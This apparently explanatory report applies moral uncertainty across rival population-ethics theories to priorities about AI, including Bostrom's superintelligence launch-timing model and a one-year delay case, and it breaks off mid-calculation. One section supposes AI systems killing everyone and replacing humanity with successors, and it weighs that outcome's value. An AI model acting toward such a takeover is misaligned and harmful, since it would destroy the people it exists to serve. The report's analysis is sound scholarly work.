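# Combining credences in rival theories of population ethics to set priorities for the effects of AI

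## The theories and the rule for combining them

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies choices affecting how many people ever live, or which people they are. Examples include deciding whether to have a child and setting a climate policy that changes how many people the Earth can support. Advanced AI raises the same questions on a larger scale, because it may determine how many people and digital minds (minds that run on computers) ever exist. It may also lengthen or end the lives of people now alive.

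Many of these choices are between an option that does more for people who already exist and one that makes it more likely that many good lives will exist later. Philosophers disagree about whether those later lives are a reason to choose the second option, and someone who cannot settle the disagreement still has to act. One proposal is that she assign each theory a credence, which is her probability that it is true, and weight its verdict by that credence and by how much is at stake according to that theory.

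### Six ways of valuing a population

The theories are axiologies, which rank outcomes as better or worse, and the ones below also give the size of the difference. They evaluate outcomes using well-being, a number for how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. A life is worth living if its well-being is above zero.

In a simple example, 100 people, the first who have ever lived, choose between two futures. In Richer, each of them has a lifetime well-being of 12 and nobody comes after them. In Larger, each of them has a lifetime well-being of 10, and 100 more people come to exist, each with a lifetime well-being of 6.

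On the Total View, an outcome is as good as the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it, so Larger is better. On the Average View, an outcome is as good as the average lifetime well-being of everyone in it, so Richer is better, with an average of 12 compared with 8 in Larger. Half of that gap arises because the existing people are worse off in Larger, and half because Larger adds people whose lives are good but below the average.

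Variable-value views are a compromise between the Total View and the Average View. An extra good life adds less the more people there are, so these views resemble the Total View in a small population and the Average View in a large one. They multiply average well-being by a function g of population size, which rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling it never reaches. A simple example is g(n) = n ÷ (1 + n/K), where K is the ceiling. The ranking can depend on K, since Larger ranks above Richer when K is 1,000 but below it when K is 100.

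On a critical-level view, adding a life makes an outcome better only if its well-being is above a fixed level, usually written α. If α is 5, each of the 100 newcomers in Larger adds 1 rather than 6. Their total contribution of 100 is less than the 200 that the existing people lose, so Larger is worse. Larger is better if α is below 4, and when α is 0 the critical-level view is identical to the Total View.

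Each of these four views can count the creation of a happy person as an improvement in itself. Many people find that hard to accept, and the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up their position in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." As Greaves explains in *Population axiology*, if an extra happy life makes the world better, then there is presumably some moral reason to create one, even if other considerations easily override it, and many people deny that there is any such reason. A person-affecting view is any view on which creating a happy person does not in itself make things better. Most people who hold such a view still think it bad to create a miserable person.

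Presentism and necessitarianism are person-affecting views with simple value functions. Presentism counts only people who exist by the time of the choice, and necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whichever option is chosen. In the toy case these are the same 100 people, so both views favour Richer by 200. The views disagree if we add 50 people who will come to exist next year whichever option is chosen, with lives at 5 in Richer and 10 in Larger. Presentism still favours Richer by 200 because it excludes them. Necessitarianism includes them, and their total gain of 250 puts Larger ahead by 50.

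The table gives the value functions and applies them to the original toy case. Here n is the number of people who ever live and w is their average lifetime well-being. The philosophers Greaves and Ord set out the functions in much the same form in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*.

| View | Value of an outcome | Richer | Larger | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total View | n × w | 1,200 | 1,600 | Larger |
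| Average View | w | 12 | 8 | Richer |
| Variable-value view, ceiling 1,000 | w × g(n) | 1,091 | 1,333 | Larger |
| Variable-value view, ceiling 100 | w × g(n) | 600 | 533 | Richer |
| Critical-level view, α = 5 | n × (w − α) | 700 | 600 | Richer |
| Presentism | n × w, for people who exist by the time of the choice | 1,200 | 1,000 | Richer |
| Necessitarianism | n × w, for people who exist on either option | 1,200 | 1,000 | Richer |

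The figures in a row are on one scale. Figures in different rows need not be.

### Why informed people stay unsure

The Total View has a famous problem, which Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Ryberg (2019) reproduces his original wording in *Repugnant Conclusion*. It says that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. For example, ten billion people at well-being 100 have a total well-being of one trillion, and so do ten trillion people at 0.1. With one more person at 0.1, the larger population is better according to the Total View.

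Defenders of the Total View reply that the intuition is unreliable here, because people have no feel for numbers this large and, when they try to picture a life barely worth living, may picture one that is actually bad (replies collected in *Population Ethics*, Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023). This is a fair reason to trust the intuition less, but it falls well short of showing that the intuition is wrong.

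The Average View avoids the repugnant conclusion but has an arguably worse implication. If 100 people have lives at 10, adding one person at −10, a life dominated by suffering, lowers the average to about 9.8, while adding 100 people at 5 lowers it to 7.5. The Average View therefore implies that it is better to add the one miserable life than the hundred good ones, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. A critical-level view with α at 5 has the same implication if the hundred added lives are at 4, because each subtracts 1, for a total loss of 100, while the miserable life subtracts only 15. Lowering α makes this problem less severe, but then enormous numbers of lives just above the lowered level can outweigh any flourishing population, which is a milder form of the repugnant conclusion. Variable-value views of the kind in the table also entail the sadistic conclusion.

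Person-affecting views also have implausible implications. Suppose two futures are equally good for present people, but everyone who comes to exist after today has a blissful life in one and a hellish life in the other. On presentism the two futures are equally good, which Greaves calls obviously absurd. On necessitarianism, adding an option can reverse the ranking of the existing ones. Suppose a parent can give a future child a wonderful life, or a much poorer one that is very slightly more convenient for the parent. The wonderful life is better, since the child exists either way. But if the parent can also choose not to have the child, she no longer exists on every option, so her interests no longer count and the poorer life becomes the better choice.

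An argument of Parfit's, which does not assume the Total View, suggests that even a cleverer theory would have difficulty escaping these problems. Suppose there are 100 people at welfare level 10, and 100 others are added at level 6, harming nobody. It is hard to see how this could make things worse. Suppose all 200 are then brought to level 9. This looks like an improvement, because the total and the average both rise and the inequality disappears. So 200 people at 9 are better than 100 at 10, at least if any two outcomes can be compared. Repeating the two steps often enough leads to a vast population with lives barely worth living, which by the same reasoning is better than the original 100 people at 10.

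Gustaf Arrhenius, Yew-Kwang Ng and others have turned this kind of reasoning into impossibility theorems, which prove that no axiology can meet every condition on certain short lists. Each condition looks compelling on its own. Examples are avoiding the repugnant conclusion, avoiding the sadistic conclusion, and not ranking an unequal distribution above an equal one with a higher total. One response is to accept the repugnant conclusion, since the Total View meets all the other conditions, and Chappell and colleagues report that a growing number of ethicists do so. Others question the theorems' assumptions about the scale of well-being or about whether all outcomes are comparable. The theorems do not settle which condition or assumption to give up, and Greaves and Ord conclude that any honest enquirer has to be uncertain.

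A more general reason for modesty is that people are overconfident about most things. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) cites psychological research in which subjects who claimed to be 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can score moral beliefs in that way, so the evidence is indirect, but it would be odd if ethics were an exception.

### From credences to a choice

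Uncertainty about morality differs from uncertainty about facts in that it can remain even when all the relevant facts are known. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) gives the example of a government considering a carbon tax that would make present people poorer and future people better off. Its members know exactly what the tax would do, but they do not know whether to introduce it. They are unsure how to weigh future people's interests against those of people alive now, and more climate modelling would not resolve that.

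Expected utility theory is the standard rule for dealing with uncertainty about facts. A case by the philosopher Frank Jackson shows how it works, using numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it, an outcome worth 90. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely, worth 100, and the other will kill the patient, worth −100, but Jill can't tell which is which. Multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results gives 90 for drug A and 0 for each of the others. Jill should therefore prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs is better.

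Applying the same idea to morality takes one more concept. An axiology ranks outcomes, and that alone does not tell anyone what to do. A person may accept the Total View about which outcomes are better and also believe that she must not kill an innocent person to bring the better outcome about. Choiceworthiness takes in everything of this sort: it is how strongly a moral theory favours an option, all things considered. The rule for moral uncertainty is then to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

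**EC(A) = C(T₁) × EV₁(A) + C(T₂) × EV₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × EVₙ(A)**

C(T₁) is the person's credence in theory T₁, and EV₁(A) is the expected value of option A on that theory, which is the sum of the values T₁ gives to A's possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Each theory's expected value therefore accounts for doubts about facts, while the credences used as weights account for doubts about morality. When only axiologies are in doubt, the rule is called maximising expected moral value. Greaves and Ord treat the result as an overall ranking of options by value, from which someone can choose the highest option either without restriction or within limits, such as a ban on killing.

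Suppose a person has 60% credence in presentism and 40% in the Total View, and must choose between Richer and a riskier version of Larger. In this version, the existing 100 people still end up at 10, but instead of 100 certain newcomers, there is a 10% chance that 1,000 people come to exist with lives at 6. Otherwise, nobody new does. The newcomers' expected well-being is 0.1 × 1,000 × 6 = 600, as before.

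- Richer: 0.6 × 1,200 + 0.4 × 1,200 = 1,200
- Larger: 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 1,600 = 1,240

Larger comes out ahead by 40, although this person thinks Richer is probably the better option. Richer is better by 200 under Presentism, in which the person has 60% credence, and Larger is better by 400 under the Total View, in which they have 40%. Weighted by credence, that is 120 for Richer and 160 for Larger. Larger would come out ahead with any credence in the Total View above one third.

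The sum assumed that a unit of value on presentism is worth as much as a unit on the Total View, but neither value function determines how the units compare. Multiplying the presentist figures by 1.5 changes nothing within presentism, yet it gives Richer the highest total.

### The case for the rule

The best argument for giving weight to theories one thinks probably false, rather than acting on the most likely theory alone, is a case in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord 2018), modelled on one of Jackson's. Susan has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. If Anne gets the whole dose, she ends up at well-being 50 and Charlotte dies. If Charlotte gets it all, she ends up at 100 and Anne dies. Splitting the dose leaves both at 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and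 that it counts as much as a human's. If it counts for nothing, treating Anne, treating Charlotte and splitting the dose are worth 50, 0 and 49. If it counts fully, they are worth 50, 100 and 98. Their expected values are 50, 50 and 73.5, so splitting the dose has the highest.

Splitting is second best whichever theory is true, so a rule that always selects some theory's top-ranked option will never select it. Yet splitting seems to be the only responsible choice, because either alternative risks a grave wrong for a very small gain. If that judgement is right, the rule must take into account how much is at stake as well as how probable each theory is.

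Multiplying the credence in each theory by the value it assigns to an option, then adding the results, needs a separate justification. MacAskill and colleagues rely on an analogy with uncertainty about facts. They imagine Sophie, who is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons in the relevant sense. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, which is a factual question, or about which experiences make a creature a person, which is a moral one. If different rules governed the two kinds of doubt, she might have to spend a lot of effort finding out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

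It makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths, unlike the results of coin tosses, could not have been otherwise. These probabilities measure what a person does not know, and people can be ignorant of necessary truths. The thousandth digit of π, for example, could not have been otherwise, but someone who has not worked it out can sensibly pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7.

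The analogy supports only using the same rule for moral uncertainty as for factual uncertainty, and MacAskill and colleagues leave open that the correct rule gives extra weight to bad outcomes. That could matter for the risky version of Larger, in which there is a nine in ten chance that the existing people give up 2 units each and nobody new comes to exist. Someone who thinks it right to be wary of long shots could accept the argument from analogy and still choose Richer.

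## What each theory counts among the effects of AI

The theories mostly agree about two possible effects of advanced AI: the death of everyone now alive, and longer, better lives for those people. They disagree about the loss or survival of future generations and the creation of digital minds.

The table shows how much each effect changes the value of the outcome under each theory if nobody else ever comes to exist. One unit of well-being is a year of life at today's average quality. Suppose, in round numbers, that 100 billion people have lived and died, with 30 such years each, and that the 8 billion alive today have had 30 and can expect 40 more.

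| Effect | Total View | Critical-level view, α = 50 | Average View | Presentism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive dies now | −320 billion | −320 billion | −3 | −320 billion |
| Everyone alive gets 1,400 more years instead of 40 | +10.9 trillion | +10.9 trillion | +101 | +10.9 trillion |
| A trillion future people, with 70 years each, never exist | −70 trillion | −20 trillion | −33 | 0 |
| A trillion digital minds, with 70 years each, come to exist | +70 trillion | +20 trillion | +33 | 0 |

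A critical-level view agrees with the Total View about effects on existing people. It subtracts α from each of their lives whatever happens to them, so α cancels out when outcomes are compared. For new people, α can determine whether adding them is good or bad. If α were 80 rather than 50, preventing a trillion lives of 70 years would be an improvement.

On the Average View, the value of an effect depends on who else exists. Longer lives for existing people raise the average by 101 years if nobody comes after them, but by about 2 years if five trillion people come after them. New people easily raise the average here because it is so low to date.

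### Superintelligence and the people already alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines the first two effects in detail. He asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if only the interests of existing people count. He calls this a person-affecting perspective, which is presentism in this report's terms.

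He begins with a choice between launching at once and never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at the level of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. That is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or around 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

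**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any x below about 97%. That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

Since the alternative in this comparison is never launching, a high threshold is no argument against waiting a while. Bostrom therefore adds a timing model, in which safety research reduces the risk each year while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Let p be the current probability that a launch kills everyone, and r the annual rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before a launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Maximising expected life-years gives a rule that simplifies to this: keep waiting as long as

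**r × p + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p)**

The first term on the left is the amount by which another year of research reduces the risk, and m₁ is a small credit for the year of life lived while waiting. The right-hand side is the chance of dying during that year and so missing a launch that would have succeeded. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
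|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8.2 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

A long wait is justified only when the initial risk is high and research moves at an intermediate speed. If research is very slow, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If research is very fast, it soon removes most of the risk, so a long wait is unnecessary.

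The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short wait. It assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, so 2.5% of people die in the first year. By Bostrom's own count, about 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.78% of 8 billion. The actual rate is lower because most people's chance of dying is low now and will rise as they age. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the model's rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to 19%. With the actual death rate, that threshold drops to about 6%, or somewhat higher as the population ages.

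Bostrom also tries several refinements to the basic model. With an initial risk of 20%, and research removing 10% of it a year, the best wait in the basic model is 8.1 months. Discounting future years at 3% annually lengthens the wait to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries of extra life then count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. If each further year of life is worth less to a person than the one before, the wait goes back up to 1.1 years. The best wait is rarely many decades, but it can shift by a few years depending on assumptions that nobody can check.

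A further model separates the time before a system capable of superintelligence exists from a pause between building it and deploying it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly and use it in their work. It can therefore be worth hurrying to reach that stage, and often best to pause there for some months or a few years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Giving extra weight to the worst-off generally favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails, and those who are old or sick also have less time to wait for a safer one.

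He acknowledges that his analysis leaves out the impersonal perspective, on which people who might never exist also count, and a set of "arcane" considerations that includes digital minds with moral status. He also acknowledges that nobody controls the launch date in the way the models assume, and that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful developers or turn into a permanent ban. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

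### Objections and replies

Critics have mostly attacked the choice of perspective. In comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that a count of life-years leaves out things that existing people want, such as happy lives for their children and the world's survival. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the perspective all things considered, though it could be part of a more plausible view or one caucus in a "moral parliament". He added that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He said the desire for the world to survive belonged in the separate analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

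That last reply is weak because, if people's lives go better when their wishes come true, existing people who wish for humanity to continue have an interest in its continuing, and a person-affecting view should count that interest. The models omit it, so they are narrower than the view they are meant to represent.

Another commenter, habryka, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that philosophers routinely work out what follows from positions they do not hold, and that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future people. Habryka accepted that governments care less about future people, but said that caring less is very different from not minding extinction so long as everyone alive stays happy. He is right about that, and the difference matters to anyone weighing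 theories by credence, because a small concern for future people can change the answer.

One commenter rebuilt the basic timing model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the initial risk was 20% and research removed 10% of it a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Existing people would still expect to live another 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 if they considered only themselves.

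The same commenter noticed that the arithmetic treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. The two are not equivalent under the Total View, because the surviving 3% could have descendants. Bostrom replied that he had said only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that a 97% risk was acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected life-years are equal.

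The models also include no outcome worse than death. Another critic thought that AI that obeys only the powerful would probably lead to permanent servitude. Presentism would count such a future as a loss to the people living in it, perhaps a much greater loss than death, so this objection applies even if only existing people matter.

Others asked why we should assume that people would die at the usual age without superintelligence, since ordinary medicine might slow ageing or cryonics (freezing people for later revival) might work. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait. In one of his models, death rates fall sharply before the launch and the recommended pauses lengthen, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is, so it is hard to know how much weight the main results deserve.

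In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk. Kulveit had earlier complained that the surgery analogy ignores what the patient wants, and Bostrom answered that someone can analyse the trade-offs without settling who should decide. That answer is fair as far as the analysis goes, but Haggstrom also suspects that readers will treat the analysis as a recommendation to hurry, with disclaimers added to deflect criticism. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible when Kulveit raised a similar worry.

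### The value of the future on the Total View

Haggstrom finds the focus on existing people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) contrasts most sharply, since it starts from the Total View and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

That paper estimates how many lives the nearby universe could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could sustain 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at a time. Digital minds would allow far more. Bostrom estimates that one star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could run around 10³⁸ simulated lives every century. Even on the biological estimate, each second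 of delay in settling the supercluster loses the potential for over ten trillion people.

Bostrom argues that reducing the risk of never settling other galaxies matters more than settling them sooner, though he acknowledges that the losses from delay seem to be an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the available value, whereas never settling them loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years and its value accumulates evenly, a 10-million-year delay loses 1% of that value, which equals the expected gain from cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point. If the future lasts several billion years, the same cut in risk is worth more than 10 million years of delay. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about one part in a billion.

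The risk in question is existential risk, which Bostrom defines as a risk of annihilating intelligent life that originated on Earth, or of permanently and drastically curtailing its potential. The argument assumes that each additional good life adds to the total however many there already are, and that later lives do not count for less merely because they are later. It does not depend on exact population estimates. The Total View meets both conditions, as does a critical-level view if future lives are above α. The Average View fails the first, since a longer future at the same quality hardly changes the average. It can still give strong reasons to avoid extinction if later people would be much better off than earlier ones.

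*Astronomical Waste* also contains an early version of the 2026 paper's argument. Its last section notes that some existing people might live long enough to benefit from these resources. Someone who cares mainly about existing people would therefore have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age first, and would put more emphasis on speed. Bostrom's arguments about timing have therefore changed less than Haggstrom suggests, though the later paper applies only one of the two perspectives.

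### Digital minds and AI successors

Bostrom counted simulated lives in the same way as biological ones. None of the value functions depends on biology, so a digital mind with well-being counts the same as a human with equal well-being. Whether digital minds can have well-being is a separate question. It matters greatly on the Total View, because Bostrom's estimate of digital lives is about 10¹⁵ times his estimate of biological lives.

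It may also be unclear where one digital mind's life ends and another's begins, a problem that rarely arises for people. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a contented digital worker for a day each and then deletes them. On the Total View, this adds about 2,740 years of good life. On a critical-level view with α at 5, each copy has well-being of less than 0.003 and falls short of the critical level by almost 5, so together they make the outcome worse by nearly 5 million. But if all the copies are stages of a single life, that life has well-being of 2,740 and makes the outcome better by 2,735. The Average View also depends on how the lives are counted, since a million separate, very short lives lower the average while one very long life raises it. On presentism, the copies don't count unless the mind already exists or is a continuation of an existing person whose brain someone has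 scanned.

If AI systems killed everyone and then built their own civilisation, presentism would treat this like any other extinction, because existing people would lose their remaining years and the successors would not count. On the Total View, the outcome may not be a great loss. It may not be an existential catastrophe by the 2003 definition, because the successors would be intelligent life that originated on Earth.

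The Total View gives positive value to the lives of AI successors only if they have well-being, whether because they are conscious or for some other reason, and their lives are good. The total value then depends on how good the lives are and how many there are. Being intelligent doesn't guarantee that the successors have well-being or good lives. A civilisation of highly capable machines with no experiences might contain no well-being, and one that used suffering to train its workers could be far worse than an empty universe.

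One way to estimate the expected value of the successors' future is as s times the value of the human one. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the successors flourish as much as humanity would have, and that otherwise they have no well-being, should set s at 0.3. Preventing a takeover then secures only 70% of the human future's value, since the rest would have existed anyway. If s is above 1, humanity's replacement is an improvement according to the Total View, apart from the loss to existing people. If s is negative, preventing a takeover matters even more than preventing extinction that leaves no successors. There is little evidence about any of these quantities, so even someone confident in the Total View can have no idea what s is.

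### The one-year delay case

Delays of about a year are under serious discussion. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reason, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, was that the risk could fall greatly if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities and developers used that time to make AI systems safer. In a follow-up that November, he still called stopping or pausing development "infeasible and undesirable", according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

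A simplified choice makes it possible to compare the theories. Someone can launch advanced AI now or exactly one year later. The following figures are stipulations, not forecasts:

- There are 8 billion people alive, and 0.775% of them die during the year if the launch waits. This is close to the actual death rate.
- A launch now has a 10% chance of killing everyone and leaving nobody to come after them. Waiting a year reduces this to 9.9%.
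- After a successful launch, everyone then alive gets 1,400 more years of life.
- Humanity's survival also leads to 7 × 10¹⁵ life-years for future people, equivalent to 7 billion people living for a million years. Waiting does not shorten this future.

The last stipulation makes little difference. If waiting did remove one of those million years, the loss would be 7 billion life-years, about a thousandth of the gain from the lower risk.

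On presentism the expected life-years for each existing person are:

- Launch now: 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260
- Launch in a year: 1 + (0.99225 × 0.901 × 1,400) = 1,252.6

The 1 is the year people live through while they wait, and 0.99225 is the proportion who survive it. Launching now yields about 7.4 more life-years per person, or 5.9 × 10¹⁰ in total. Necessitarianism gives nearly the same answer because, as Bostrom pointed out in 2003, actions with large effects on the future also change which people are conceived, so hardly anyone born much later exists under both options.

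The Total View includes that loss, but it also includes future life-years. Reducing the chance of losing 7 × 10¹⁵ life-years by 0.1 percentage points is worth 7 × 10¹² life-years, so delay is better by about 6.9 × 10¹². On these figures, if a life-year counts equally on both theories, less than 1% credence in the Total View is enough for the sum to favour delay.

The results for the other two views depend on how the future life-years are divided among lives. If future people live as long as today's survivors, there are 5 trillion of them with 1,400 years each. If they have ordinary lives of 70 years, there are 100 trillion. The table shows the advantage of waiting under both assumptions, with α at 100 and the same past population as before.

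| View | Future lives of 1,400 years | Future lives of 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total View | +6.9 × 10¹² | +6.9 × 10¹² |
| Critical-level view, α = 100 | +6.4 × 10¹² | −3.1 × 10¹² |
| Average View | +1.3 | +0.05 |
| Presentism | −5.9 × 10¹⁰ | −5.9 × 10¹⁰ |

The ranking reverses on the critical-level view because a life of 70 years is below a critical level of 100. A future full of such lives is then worse than none, so reducing the risk of extinction makes things worse. The Average View favours waiting in both columns. Its figures are changes in average lifetime well-being, not totals, so their small size does not mean that less is at stake.

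Including AI successors would reduce the advantage of waiting under the Total View but would not easily reverse it. If the 10% risk is a risk of AI takeover, and the successors' future would be worth 90% as much as the human one, waiting is still better by 6.4 × 10¹¹. The Total View favours launching now only if the successors' future would be worth more than about 99% as much as the human one.

Presentism and the Total View disagree about waiting a year only if the year cuts the risk by between about 0.001 and 0.63 percentage points. Before counting any reduction in risk, each existing person loses about 8.8 expected life-years by waiting. Each percentage point of risk reduction adds back about 13.9, so presentism favours waiting if the cut is more than 0.63 points. The Total View favours it if the cut is more than 0.001 points, since each point is worth about 7 × 10¹³ life-years and existing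 people lose 7 × 10¹⁰ in total. With an initial risk of 50% instead of 10%, the upper limit drops to 0.32 points, because people who die while waiting lose a smaller chance of a long life.

Someone who shares Amodei's hopes for an extra year may find no conflict between presentism and the Total View. If a year of careful work cut the risk from 10% to 9%, existing people would gain about 5 life-years each by waiting, so both theories would favor waiting. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that a year or two is enough to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The first year could still achieve a lot. But if it removes only a hundredth of the risk, as in the stipulated case, the choice depends on whether future people count. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the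 size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments. If so, whether the theories conflict may depend on how well developers and governments use the year.

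## Why large future populations dominate the sum

In the one-year delay case, a credence of less than 1% in the Total View is enough for the sum to favour waiting, even if the rest of a person's credence is in presentism. This is called overpowering: a theory with low credence determines the result because far more is at stake on that theory. Greaves and Ord showed that this tends to happen in choices affecting large populations. For any credence in the Total View above zero, maximising expected moral value selects the option that is best on that view if enough people are involved.

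Greaves and Ord's argument assumes that each theory is cardinal, meaning that it gives the size of the difference between two outcomes as well as their order. Each theory must also be complete, so that any two outcomes are comparable, and its rankings must contain no cycles. Finally, there must be an exchange rate between the theories that does not change as the population grows. Greaves and Ord call the conditions on the theories a serious restriction, since anyone unsure about population ethics should plausibly have some credence in theories that don't meet them.

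### Three cases with growing populations

The simplest case is adding one person. Suppose everyone in a population has a well-being of 10, and one more person could come to exist with a well-being of 5 without affecting anyone else. The table shows how much adding this person changes the value of the outcome.

| Existing population | Total View | Average View | Variable-value view, ceiling 1,000 | Presentism and necessitarianism |
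|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +5 | −0.05 | +3.7 | 0 |
| 10,000 | +5 | −0.0005 | −0.37 | 0 |
| 1 million | +5 | −0.000005 | −0.005 | 0 |

On the Total View, the extra life adds 5 whatever the size of the population. On the Average View, it makes things worse, but one person hardly changes the average of a million. On the variable-value view, it is an improvement in the smallest population and a loss in the larger ones, and that loss also shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

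Now suppose someone has 1% credence in the Total View and 99% in the Average View, and treats one unit of average well-being as worth a million units of total well-being. The Total View contributes 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 in favour of adding the person. In a population of N, the Average View contributes 0.99 × 1,000,000 × 5 ÷ (N + 1) against it. The Average View's contribution is larger until the population reaches about 99 million, and smaller above that. A different exchange rate would change this threshold, but the Total View would still outweigh the Average View in any large enough population.

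Splitting credence between the Total View and the Average View makes the sum follow the Total View when the population is large. This is an odd result for anyone drawn to variable-value views, which instead resemble the Average View at that size.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that the fixed exchange rate is a bigger assumption than it looks. Suppose the two theories must agree on how much it matters to give one existing person an extra unit of well-being. In a population of N people, the extra unit raises the total by 1 and the average by 1/N, so a unit of average well-being must be worth N units of total well-being. In any large population, the newcomer then makes the outcome better by 5 on the Total View and worse by almost 5 on the Average View, and the theory with the higher credence determines whether adding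 the newcomer is better overall. Mogensen's own example is a rule that equalises the theories' stakes within each choice, which makes overpowering impossible when there are only two options.

Extinction risk is different because the Total View's stakes grow with the size of the future population, while those of its rivals level off. Suppose 100 people each have a well-being of 10. If they choose Safe, their well-being stays at 10 and future people will have a well-being of 12. If they choose Risky, their own well-being rises to 10.1, but there is a 1% chance that nobody comes after them. The table shows how much better Safe is than Risky.

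| Future people | Total View | Average View | Variable-value view, ceiling 1,000 | Presentism and necessitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +110 | +0.008 | +48 | −10 |
| 100,000 | +11,990 | +0.019 | +110 | −10 |
| 10 million | +1,199,990 | +0.019 | +111 | −10 |

Presentism and necessitarianism favour Risky by 10 however many future people there might be. On the Average View, extinction lowers average welfare by at most 1.9, from close to 12 to 10.1, so a 1% chance of extinction lowers the expected average by at most 0.019. If future lives had a welfare of 8 instead of 12, the Average View would favour Risky, but never by more than 0.1.

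In the third case, present people can give up some well-being to settle other planets. If the settlers' lives are worth living, each new settlement adds the same amount of value on the Total View, so the gain has no upper limit. The loss on presentism is fixed, because it consists only of what present people give up. Settlement may also be worse on the Average View if the settlers' well-being is low, but the average can't fall below that level, so this loss has a limit too.

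In all three cases, as the population grows, the stakes on the Total View increase without limit relative to the stakes on its rivals. Adding people only strengthens the option that the Total View favours, so once that option ranks first, it stays first at every larger population size. A small chance of a very large population can have the same effect as the certainty of a smaller one.

### Estimates with realistic numbers

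Greaves and Ord made rough estimates to check whether real populations are large enough, since a result about limits doesn't show this. They compared the Total View with a person-affecting theory and assumed that a benefit to an existing person is worth the same under both theories.

For extinction risk, they supposed that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people each century, each living for 100 years. That makes 7 × 10¹³ future people. They also supposed that the present generation could reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gave up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being.

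- The lower risk is worth 7 × 10¹³ ÷ 100,000 = 7 × 10⁸ lives.
- The sacrifice costs 7 × 10⁹ × 0.001 = 7 × 10⁶ lives.

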